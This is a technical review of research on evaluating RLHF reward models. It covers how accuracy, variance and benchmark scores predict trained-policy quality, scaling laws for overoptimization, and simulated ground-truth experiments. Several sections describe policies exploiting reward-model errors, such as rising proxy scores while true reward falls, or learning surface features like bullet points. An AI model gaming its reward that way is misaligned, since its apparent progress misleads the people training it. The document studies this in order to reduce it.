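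Variance alone was a weaker predictor in the other runs, which all used the smaller Pythia-1B. The table shows correlations with the true gain after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Same, scores normalized by the variance within prompts | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
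| Pythia-1B, another model as ground truth | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' training data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

The combined measure had the highest correlation in all five experiments. In the last one, though, the five trained reward models had similar variances, and no measure predicted much. Variance seems to add useful information to accuracy, but the evidence that variance alone is a better measure than accuracy comes mostly from one experiment.

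In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, though, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned model and could then fall because of overoptimization. The best choice of reward model therefore depends on how long the developer plans to train. Training on the accurate models also took less KL divergence to reach a given true reward.

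### The same reward models with other policies

Razin and colleagues tested whether the best reward model differs between policies by training six policies with each of four public reward models. The table shows the gain in ground-truth reward, averaged over three runs. The scores in the header are from RewardBench, the accuracy benchmark that preceded RewardBench 2.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2B (88.4) | Tulu-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
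|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

A different reward model came first with each of the three smallest policies, but GRM-Llama-3B came first with all the larger ones. Some of these leads are no larger than the variation between runs. When Razin and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.2-1B experiment with GRPO, Tulu-8B lost its clear lead, and all four reward models finished close together.

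Choosing a reward model by variance alone is risky. For every policy, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it was also the least accurate on each policy's responses, and it produced the smallest true gain for four of the six policies.

### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

The idea that a learner may do better with a reward other than its designer's is older than RLHF for language models. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) showed that many reward functions can outperform the natural one for a task, even on simple problems. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues) describes the optimal reward problem, in which the designer evaluates the agent's behavior with one reward function and may choose a different one to guide it.

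Suppose a robot in a maze plans only one step ahead, and the designer cares only about whether it gets out. A reward for reaching the exit gives the robot no guidance until it is next to the exit, whereas a reward that rises along the correct path leads it out. A robot that could plan the whole route would need only the reward for reaching the exit.

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, define the optimal reward as the one that leads a particular agent, learning in a particular environment, to earn as much of the designer's reward as possible. They argue that every real agent is limited in computation, data or what it can represent, and that a well-chosen reward can compensate for these limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the same argument in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*.

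This criterion is close to the decision loss, but it evaluates a reward by what a limited optimizer does with it instead of by the best decision under it. Optimizing it is also a bilevel problem, since testing a reward requires training an agent. Singh and colleagues searched through all the candidate rewards, which is too slow for larger problems. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead adjusts the reward by gradient ascent while the agent is acting. According to the survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), researchers later studied when an agent should use its limited computation to improve the reward rather than to plan its next actions.

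Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards For Fast Learning*, point out that many rewards lead to the same optimal behavior but differ in how fast an agent learns it. They recommend rewards with a wide gap between the best action and the alternatives. All of this work assumes that the designer can compute the reward they care about. In RLHF the designer can't, and so doesn't know which departures from that reward would help.

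### Errors that help

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) worked out which reward model errors slow training, which make no difference and which speed it up. They analyzed a single prompt with exact gradients and no KL penalty.

| Error in the reward model | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: can cause overoptimization |
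| A bad response gets a middling score and is more likely than the best one | Harmful: training can stall at the bad response |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Benign, unless it is the best response |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign in a short enough run |
| A mediocre response gets a low score and is more likely than the best one | Beneficial: prevents a stall |

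The fourth row is consistent with the example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, in which an overrated response went from 1% of the policy's output to nearly all of it. They considered the policy at the end of training, whereas Shang and colleagues fix the training time in advance. The starting probability below which a response's error stays harmless shrinks exponentially with the length of the run.

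Training on the true reward can at first make the best response less likely, as one of Shang and colleagues' demonstrations shows. The best of five responses has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the other three −1. The policy starts out writing the mediocre response 50% of the time and the best one 5% of the time, so its average reward is 0. The mediocre response's logit then rises at a speed of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the best one's at only 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the mediocre response's faster rise lowers the probability of the best one.

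The policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time, and it then learns slowly because the rewards barely vary. When it writes that response 99% of the time and the best one 1%, the reward variance is 0.0004, compared with 0.82 at the start. If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response is above average, so its share rises from the beginning. In a calculation of both runs from these starting values, the best response reaches a 50% share more than a thousand times sooner with the wrong reward.

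The wrong reward also has lower initial variance than the true reward, 0.19 against 0.82. A developer who picked the reward with the higher initial variance would get the true reward, which trains the policy more slowly. Progress on the true reward stalls because its variance collapses during training, and a developer can't see that by measuring only the initial policy.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof treats the responses as unrelated. If the mediocre and best responses share features, making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and giving the mediocre response a middling score may even be necessary for the policy to reach the best one. If their features conflict, the delay gets longer. A mediocre essay and an excellent one probably have a lot in common, so the example of five unrelated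 responses may exaggerate the problem for language models.

They looked for such stalls in a task with partial credit, in which the small model Qwen3-1.7B had to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

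### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to modify ranking accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts an example as correct if the preferred response scores higher than every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

highest rejected score < the larger of ( preferred score, policy's average score )

The policy's average reward is an estimate from ten sampled responses to the same prompt. Suppose it is 1.5, and the reward model gives the preferred response 0.8 and the rejected one 1.0. The order is wrong, but the measure doesn't count this as a mistake because training will still tend to make the rejected response less likely. Training will also tend to make the preferred response less likely, even though it could be the best response available. This problem is more serious, and the measure doesn't count it either.

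To test the measure, they trained four small policies with 13 reward models each and repeated every run three times. ArmoRM was again the ground truth. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the true gain, recalculated from their published results. It also shows, for each kind of accuracy, how much of the best available gain a developer would lose by picking the most accurate reward model.

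| Policy | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, ordinary | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The new measure clearly helped with the two Llama policies, made little difference to the correlation for OLMo and had no effect for Qwen. The Qwen policy had no instruction training, and its average score was so low that the rejected responses almost never fell below it. No correlation reached 0.4. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.56 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, so none of these results is strong evidence by itself.

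Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to responses the policy was unlikely to write, but this didn't consistently help. When they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, both kinds of accuracy were much worse predictors of the results.

The effect of a reward model can depend heavily on the policy it trains. One reward model, internlm2-1.8b, ranked 83% of the pairs correctly, near the middle of a range from 78% to 86%. It produced the largest gain of the 13 reward models for OLMo but made the smaller Llama policy and the Qwen policy far worse than before training. A GPT model acting as judge preferred the retrained Llama policy's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this difference, as it was about 85% for both the Llama policy and OLMo.

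Shang and colleagues suggest two reasons why such measures remain weak. Rankings contain only coarse information about the ground-truth reward, which limits any measure that relies on them. The test data may also lack the prompts and responses that matter during training.

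## Experiments that simulate the ground truth with another model

Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM in place of people in their experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) because human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed.

Researchers choose a reward model, usually a large one, and treat its scores as the ground truth. This model labels pairs of responses, and the researchers may flip some labels to imitate human disagreement. They train other reward models on these labels and optimize a policy against each one. The ground-truth model then scores the trained policies' responses. To measure policy regret, the researchers also train a policy directly on the ground-truth model.

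### What a stand-in for people can show

A ground-truth model can easily score any response, so researchers can track the true reward throughout training. They can see how a reward model's errors make the policy worse when the ground truth is a neural network, but not how much worse it would get if the ground truth were human judgment. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble human judgment. The simulation also leaves out labelers' errors, since people can choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

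In one of their examples, the prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A small reward model picked "A sponge" from ten responses. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the ground-truth model scored much lower. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the ground-truth model scored slightly above the sponge. The pothole therefore counts as the better answer in this experiment, though few people would agree.

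*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) checked a simulation against human labels. Policies trained on human preferences overoptimized, meaning that people liked their answers more at first and then less as training continued. The simulation reproduced this decline when it used 13 differently prompted language models as labelers and flipped 25% of the labels. It did not reproduce the decline when a single GPT-4 prompt was the labeler, although that prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The single prompt also made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, which the human results contradicted.

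A consistent ground truth can therefore hide overoptimization that would occur with people. Overoptimization also has causes other than noise, since Gao and colleagues saw it with noise-free labels. The noisy simulation worked well for comparing training methods. Dubois and colleagues found that its ranking of methods had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from training on human feedback and evaluating with human judges.

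### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the ground truth. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons, then optimized a policy against them with best-of-n or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The ground-truth score rose at first and later fell, while the trained reward model's score kept rising.

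They described these curves with a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and initial policies. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even n = 60,000 gives a d of only about 3.2. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: gain in true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and a larger b makes the gain disappear sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at 50% of the distance at which the whole gain is gone, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 37%. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

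Larger reward models produced higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted reward models of every size, and only b fell as size increased. More data also helped, but the constants changed less regularly with the amount of data than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different ones helped.

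Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence for their hypothesis that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data are equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through greater size or more training data. If this is true, the ordinary loss is a good guide to policy quality among reward models of the same kind. But the experiment doesn't compare that loss with another one, because all the reward models were trained in the same way.

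They explain the two constants by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some high scores are partly luck, so selecting for them yields less true reward than the scores indicate, which lowers a. The later decline, governed by b, probably comes from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a toy problem with a two-dimensional action. The reward model ranked the initial policy's actions accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then fell.

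The formula can also be used to estimate how much fresh labels help. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds, training a new reward model before each, and every round follows the same curve from its beginning. The total gain is then d × (a − b × log d + b × log k), which is b × d × log k more than with a single reward model. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because the curve doesn't hold at very short distances.

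A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't raise the true reward at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that the result for the penalty may depend on their training settings.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

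Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall of the ground-truth score with openly available models and added 25% label noise. With a single reward model, a KL penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization also made the final policy considerably worse. They got better results by training five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then using either the lowest score or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Combined with a KL penalty one twentieth as strong, both methods prevented overoptimization without a notable loss in performance. Optimizing a policy against five reward models of similar accuracy can thus be much safer than optimizing it against any one of them.

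The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

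Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the rule for data that Gao and colleagues couldn't find. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The best of m independent draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average, and M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Moving the policy beyond about log(pM) therefore adds no gain and risks overoptimization.

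In their experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters served as the ground truth, and the reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak true reward with noise-free labels and about 95% or more with noisy ones. For the smallest reward model, a line in log M fitted about as well. The curve was smooth from 600 comparisons upward, which suggests that the threshold of 2,000 was specific to the earlier setup, as Gao and colleagues themselves thought possible.

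More data thus brings diminishing returns, since multiplying M by 500 in this range raises √(log M) by only 40%. The bound applies to every way of using the labels, including a loss built around the policy. But the proof treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Real reward models generalize, and a better loss might help them do so. Aouad and colleagues also tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

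### Ninety comparisons from ten reward models

All these studies follow the true reward as optimization proceeds. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, asked instead whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then optimized the same language model against each reward model with best-of-1280 and with PPO, without a KL penalty.

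Each of the ten reward models then took a turn as the ground truth for the other nine, which gives 90 pairs. For each pair, Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench and the normalized drop ratio:

gain in true reward from optimizing the reward model / gain in true reward from optimizing the ground truth

A ratio of 1 means nothing was lost, 0 means the policy didn't improve, and a negative value means it got worse. The table shows how closely accuracy tracked this ratio.

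| Measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson (linear) correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row shows how well the policy ranks if a developer picks the most accurate reward model. It is the average of 1 divided by the policy's rank among the nine, so it would be 1 if that policy always came first and about 0.31 if the developer chose a reward model at random. Accuracy is clearly useful for choosing a reward model, but reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies, especially with PPO.

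The 90 pairs contain less information than their number suggests, because they come from only ten policies per optimizer. One unlucky PPO run would affect 18 pairs, nine in which its reward model trains the policy and nine in which that model is the ground truth. When Wen and colleagues varied the KL penalty, their table for the same ten reward models showed a rank correlation of only 0.48 at zero penalty, instead of 0.61. That difference is almost as large as the one between PPO and best-of-n. With penalties of 0.05 and 0.10, accuracy predicted the overall order of the policies better, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63, but it was worse at identifying the best policy, with the mean reciprocal rank falling to 0.40 and 0.38.

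The design also favors accuracy, because the ten reward models share a base model, a dataset and a loss, and differ mainly in label noise. Accuracy predicted policy quality much less well among the more varied reward models that Shang and colleagues tested. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF results also depend on whether the reward model and the policy have the same lineage, an effect this design can't show because all ten reward models share the policy's base model.

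Wen and colleagues also used best-of-n to test reward models that differed in size or in amount of training data. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well when the models differed in training data than when they differed in size. They suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data may have been too similar for accuracy to distinguish them.

### Which responses to test on

An accuracy test works better if it uses the responses that matter for the optimizer being used. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by true reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted best when the pairs compared a top response with one from the middle. They attribute this to PPO optimizing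 harder and moving the policy toward high-ranking responses, which the reward model therefore has to judge correctly.

The source of the responses mattered less than their rank. Test pairs from the policy's base model gave a rank correlation of 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.61 for RewardBench's original pairs. For best-of-n, the original pairs had the higher correlation, 0.75 compared with 0.64. These results support on-policy testing less strongly than the regret formula would lead us to expect, although responses from similar language models may not differ enough for a clear test.

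With best-of-n, a reward model's accuracy predicted results better when it was tested on the same kind of prompts it was used on. Accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on math, while accuracy on any other category had a correlation of at most 0.34 with them. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy and results on math was only 0.15. PPO changes one policy for all prompts, so training on other categories may have affected the math answers, whereas best-of-n picks each answer separately.

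Using five responses per prompt instead of two made the test somewhat more informative, raising the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains were smaller than the variation between test sets, but the five-response tests also varied less. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts. For a fixed number of noisy human comparisons, this advantage remained for best-of-n but mostly disappeared for PPO.

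Wen and colleagues also measured calibration error, which compares the preference probabilities implied by the score gaps with how often the higher-scoring response is actually preferred. It barely predicted policy quality, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The size of the gaps matters more when there is a KL penalty, which neither optimizer had here, so calibration could still be useful in ordinary training.

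### How accuracy would predict the loss if errors were normal noise

Wen and colleagues calculated what accuracy would imply in the simplest version of Goodhart's law. The reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both have a normal distribution. Let s be the standard deviation of the true reward divided by that of the noise. The reward model misorders two responses when the difference in noise outweighs the difference in true reward and points the other way. Wen and colleagues solved the resulting integral numerically, but it has a simple closed form:

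accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(s) / π

A policy that seeks high scores collects lucky noise along with true reward, in proportion to their variances. The share of its apparent gain that is real is therefore

s² / (1 + s²)

For best-of-n, the normalized drop ratio is the square root of this share. The ratio is higher than the share because noise also inflates the apparent gain.

| Accuracy | Share of the apparent gain that is real | Normalized drop ratio |
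|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 35% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 65% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.95 |

When the reward model is 75% accurate, half of the apparent gain isn't real, but the policy still improves 71% as much as it would with a perfect reward model. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% helps far more than raising it from 80% to 90%.

If the errors were independent normal noise, accuracy would completely determine the outcome, and the true reward would never fall. The best-of-n results included clear exceptions. The true reward hardly fell under any of the other reward models when the ground truth was the one trained on unflipped labels. But it fell under nearly all of them, even at similar accuracy, when the ground truth was the one trained with 15% of its labels flipped. The errors must therefore have some structure that independent normal noise lacks. The amount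 of overoptimization also depends on which model is used as the ground truth, so the curves of Gao and colleagues, who used only one, may have different constants with another.

### The claim that moderate accuracy is best

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. Using a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with 3,853 training examples, they trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, all versions of Longformer, a language model for long texts. They then trained T5-small, T5-base and T5-large as policies, using PPO with a KL penalty. Three further reward models scored the results.

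| Task | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Training steps | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 2–2,852 | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 2–1,256 | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 30–5,730 | 70.9% |

On all three tasks and for all three policies, the best result came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models encourage overfitting. They also compared the rewards given during training with T5-small. The reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower and more variable rewards for completeness. No single pattern explains all three results. A higher average reward can't be the cause by itself, since only differences between scores affect training.

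Chen and colleagues' judges are a serious limitation. They were wrong on 22% to 30% of test examples and were barely more accurate than the best reward models they were judging. A policy that scores well with such a judge may have produced better answers or may have benefited from the judge's mistakes. The experiments of Gao and Wen and their colleagues avoid this problem because the ground-truth model defines the true reward.

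Another problem is that the reward models were checkpoints saved after anywhere from two to several thousand training steps, so accuracy changed along with everything else that changes during training, such as the spread of the scores. Chen and colleagues list a single mean and standard deviation for rescaling completeness scores. If they used these values for every checkpoint, a later checkpoint with wider gaps between scores would in effect have trained the policy under a weaker KL penalty.

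Chance alone could also produce much of the pattern. The listed settings include one random seed, and Chen and colleagues picked the best results from measurements taken at regular intervals. If ten reward models were equally good for training and their results differed only by luck, a less accurate model would beat the most accurate one nine times in ten. Telling luck apart from a real peak at moderate accuracy would require repeated runs at each level of accuracy.

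Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. Larger simulations had the opposite result on average. Gao and colleagues got better policies from larger reward models and from more data, and Wen and colleagues found that policies generally improved with accuracy. A less accurate reward model can still produce a better policy in particular cases, as one did in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but the larger simulations give developers no reason to aim for moderate accuracy.

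## Reward-model benchmarks compared with the policies they produce

Developers usually choose among finished reward models that differ in size, training data and design. Several research groups have trained policies with existing reward models and compared the results to find out which benchmark scores help with this choice.

The first widely used benchmark was RewardBench, released in 2024. It contains 2,985 prompts on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with one good and one bad response. Its score is ordinary ranking accuracy.

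### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced a rival benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), and tested it on real users. One part of PPE contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 strong language models, with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts, such as mathematics and programming problems. Each has 32 responses from the same language model, and a program checks which are correct.

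They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimization (DPO), each with a different reward model. DPO trains a policy on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, without reinforcement learning. For each of 8,000 prompts, the original model wrote 16 responses. The response that the reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and a randomly selected response became the rejected one. The reward model played no further part in training, so only the order of its scores mattered.

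Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies over six days. The table compares the resulting scores with each reward model's accuracy on PPE's checkable answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy, checkable answers | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
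| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 1172 |

Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the 44-point gap between first and last means that people would prefer the best policy's answer to the worst policy's about 56% of the time. The original model scored 1178, so training with four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. Reward model size was a poor predictor of policy quality, since the largest model came last and InternLM2-7B did much better than the 20B version.

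The two columns have a correlation of about 0.6. Accuracy on the human preference pairs was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.77, and none of the other measures that Frick and colleagues tried on those pairs did better. One of these compared the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models that wrote the answers with the human ranking, and it had almost no correlation with the policies' results. A reward model can apparently rank language models correctly overall and still misjudge too many individual answers to train a good policy.

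A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted policy quality slightly better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues put the accuracy scores for several kinds of prompt, such as coding and mathematics, on a common scale. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they used a score near the bottom of each reward model's range. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training. With nine reward models, the improvement from 0.77 to 0.80 is weak evidence by itself, but nearly all of their measures showed the same pattern.

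RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. The nine reward models were popular ones chosen partly for their high RewardBench scores, so this doesn't show that better scores make reward models worse in general. Differences among top scorers may mostly reflect how closely their developers had tuned them to the benchmark.

### Why scores stop mattering under PPO

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder, with mostly unpublished prompts from real users. To test it, they had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt, and scored the chosen responses on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of those tests. The responses came from a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. When they tried stronger models, too many of the 16 responses were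 correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference.

The PPO experiments used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Nine of the reward models descended from the same Tulu family and had been trained on similar prompts. These nine scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the reward-model benchmark, but the policies they produced all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on the tests. The lowest-scoring of the nine produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one.

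Three other reward models, trained on flipped preference labels, scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on the benchmark, and their policies reached 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The benchmark can therefore identify a bad reward model but not the best of several decent ones.

These three reward models strongly affect the overall correlation. The next table gives correlations with the RewardBench 2 score, calculated from the published results.

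| Reward models included | Number | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three trained on flipped labels | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine from the Tulu family with similar prompts | 9 | 0.72 | −0.26 |

The sign of the PPO correlation depends on whether the set includes unusable reward models. Other benchmarks give similar results on the same set. Among the 14 usable models, the original RewardBench has a correlation of −0.81 with the PPO results, similar to the negative correlation in the DPO experiment. PPE's human preference accuracy, the best predictor in the DPO experiment, has a correlation of −0.29 with the PPO results.

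The leveling off may come partly from how Malik and colleagues measured the policies. They tried various training settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint. Picking the best checkpoint avoids most overoptimization, so it hides differences in how soon further training against each reward model would have made the policy worse.

### The reward model's origin

The remaining five reward models explain the strong negative correlation. Three of them came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently afterward. These three had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, from 69.4 to 72.9, and did best in best-of-16 sampling. But their PPO policies scored only 54.5 to 56.4, little better than the model before PPO.

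In one comparison, the reward model with the lower benchmark score produced the better policy. The two reward models differed in little besides the model they were built from, with the same training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The one built from Tulu scored 67.9 on the benchmark and raised the policy's score to 60.4, while the one built from Llama scored 72.9 and raised it to only 54.5. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap.

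The last two reward models came from Tulu but were trained only on a different collection of preferences, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. Their policies reached 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that testing reward models on responses from the policy's own base model brought little or no benefit, because they varied which model generated the test responses, while Malik and colleagues varied the model from which the reward model was built. Malik and colleagues call a reward model that matches the policy "on-policy", although the term usually describes responses.

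Testing the Llama-based reward models on the initial policy's responses probably wouldn't have predicted their failure in PPO. Best-of-16 used responses from that same policy, and these models chose better ones than any of the other reward models did. Their failure must have come from something that best-of-16 doesn't measure. They may have scored responses badly once training had changed the policy, or the gaps between their scores may have been less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues did not test these explanations.

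A benchmark can still predict policy results when the reward models come from different base models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained the same Tulu model with the same KL coefficient, but used GRPO and 17 reward models built from various base models. Their benchmark, CARB, covers knowledge, values, safety and language in ten cultures. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results on cultural tests, a correlation of at least 0.77. Scores on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages, explained less than 10% for the same policies.

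### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons before choosing a response, so researchers can check the reasons as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but one trained with RRM-32B got worse on outside tests even as its reward rose.

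Lai and colleagues found that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In their example, a user froze during a presentation, and a judge compares a sympathetic answer that happens to use bullet points with a clinical one. A judge that prefers the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points labels the pair correctly, but a policy trained with that judge may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

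Gemini 3 Pro measured this by writing a reference explanation for each pair and then checking whether the judge's reasons included the decisive points. The fidelity score is the share of pairs for which both the verdict and the reasons are right. On HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences with written human feedback, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had similar accuracy (74.7% and 74.1%), but their fidelity scores were 30.6% and 44.5%. In a check on 53 examples, Gemini's decisions about the reasons mostly agreed with those of human annotators.

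The fidelity score had a far higher correlation with policy quality than accuracy did. Using seven reward models, including RRM-32B, reproduces the published correlations. The last two columns show the correlations without RRM-32B.

| Test set | Accuracy | Fidelity score | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
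| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

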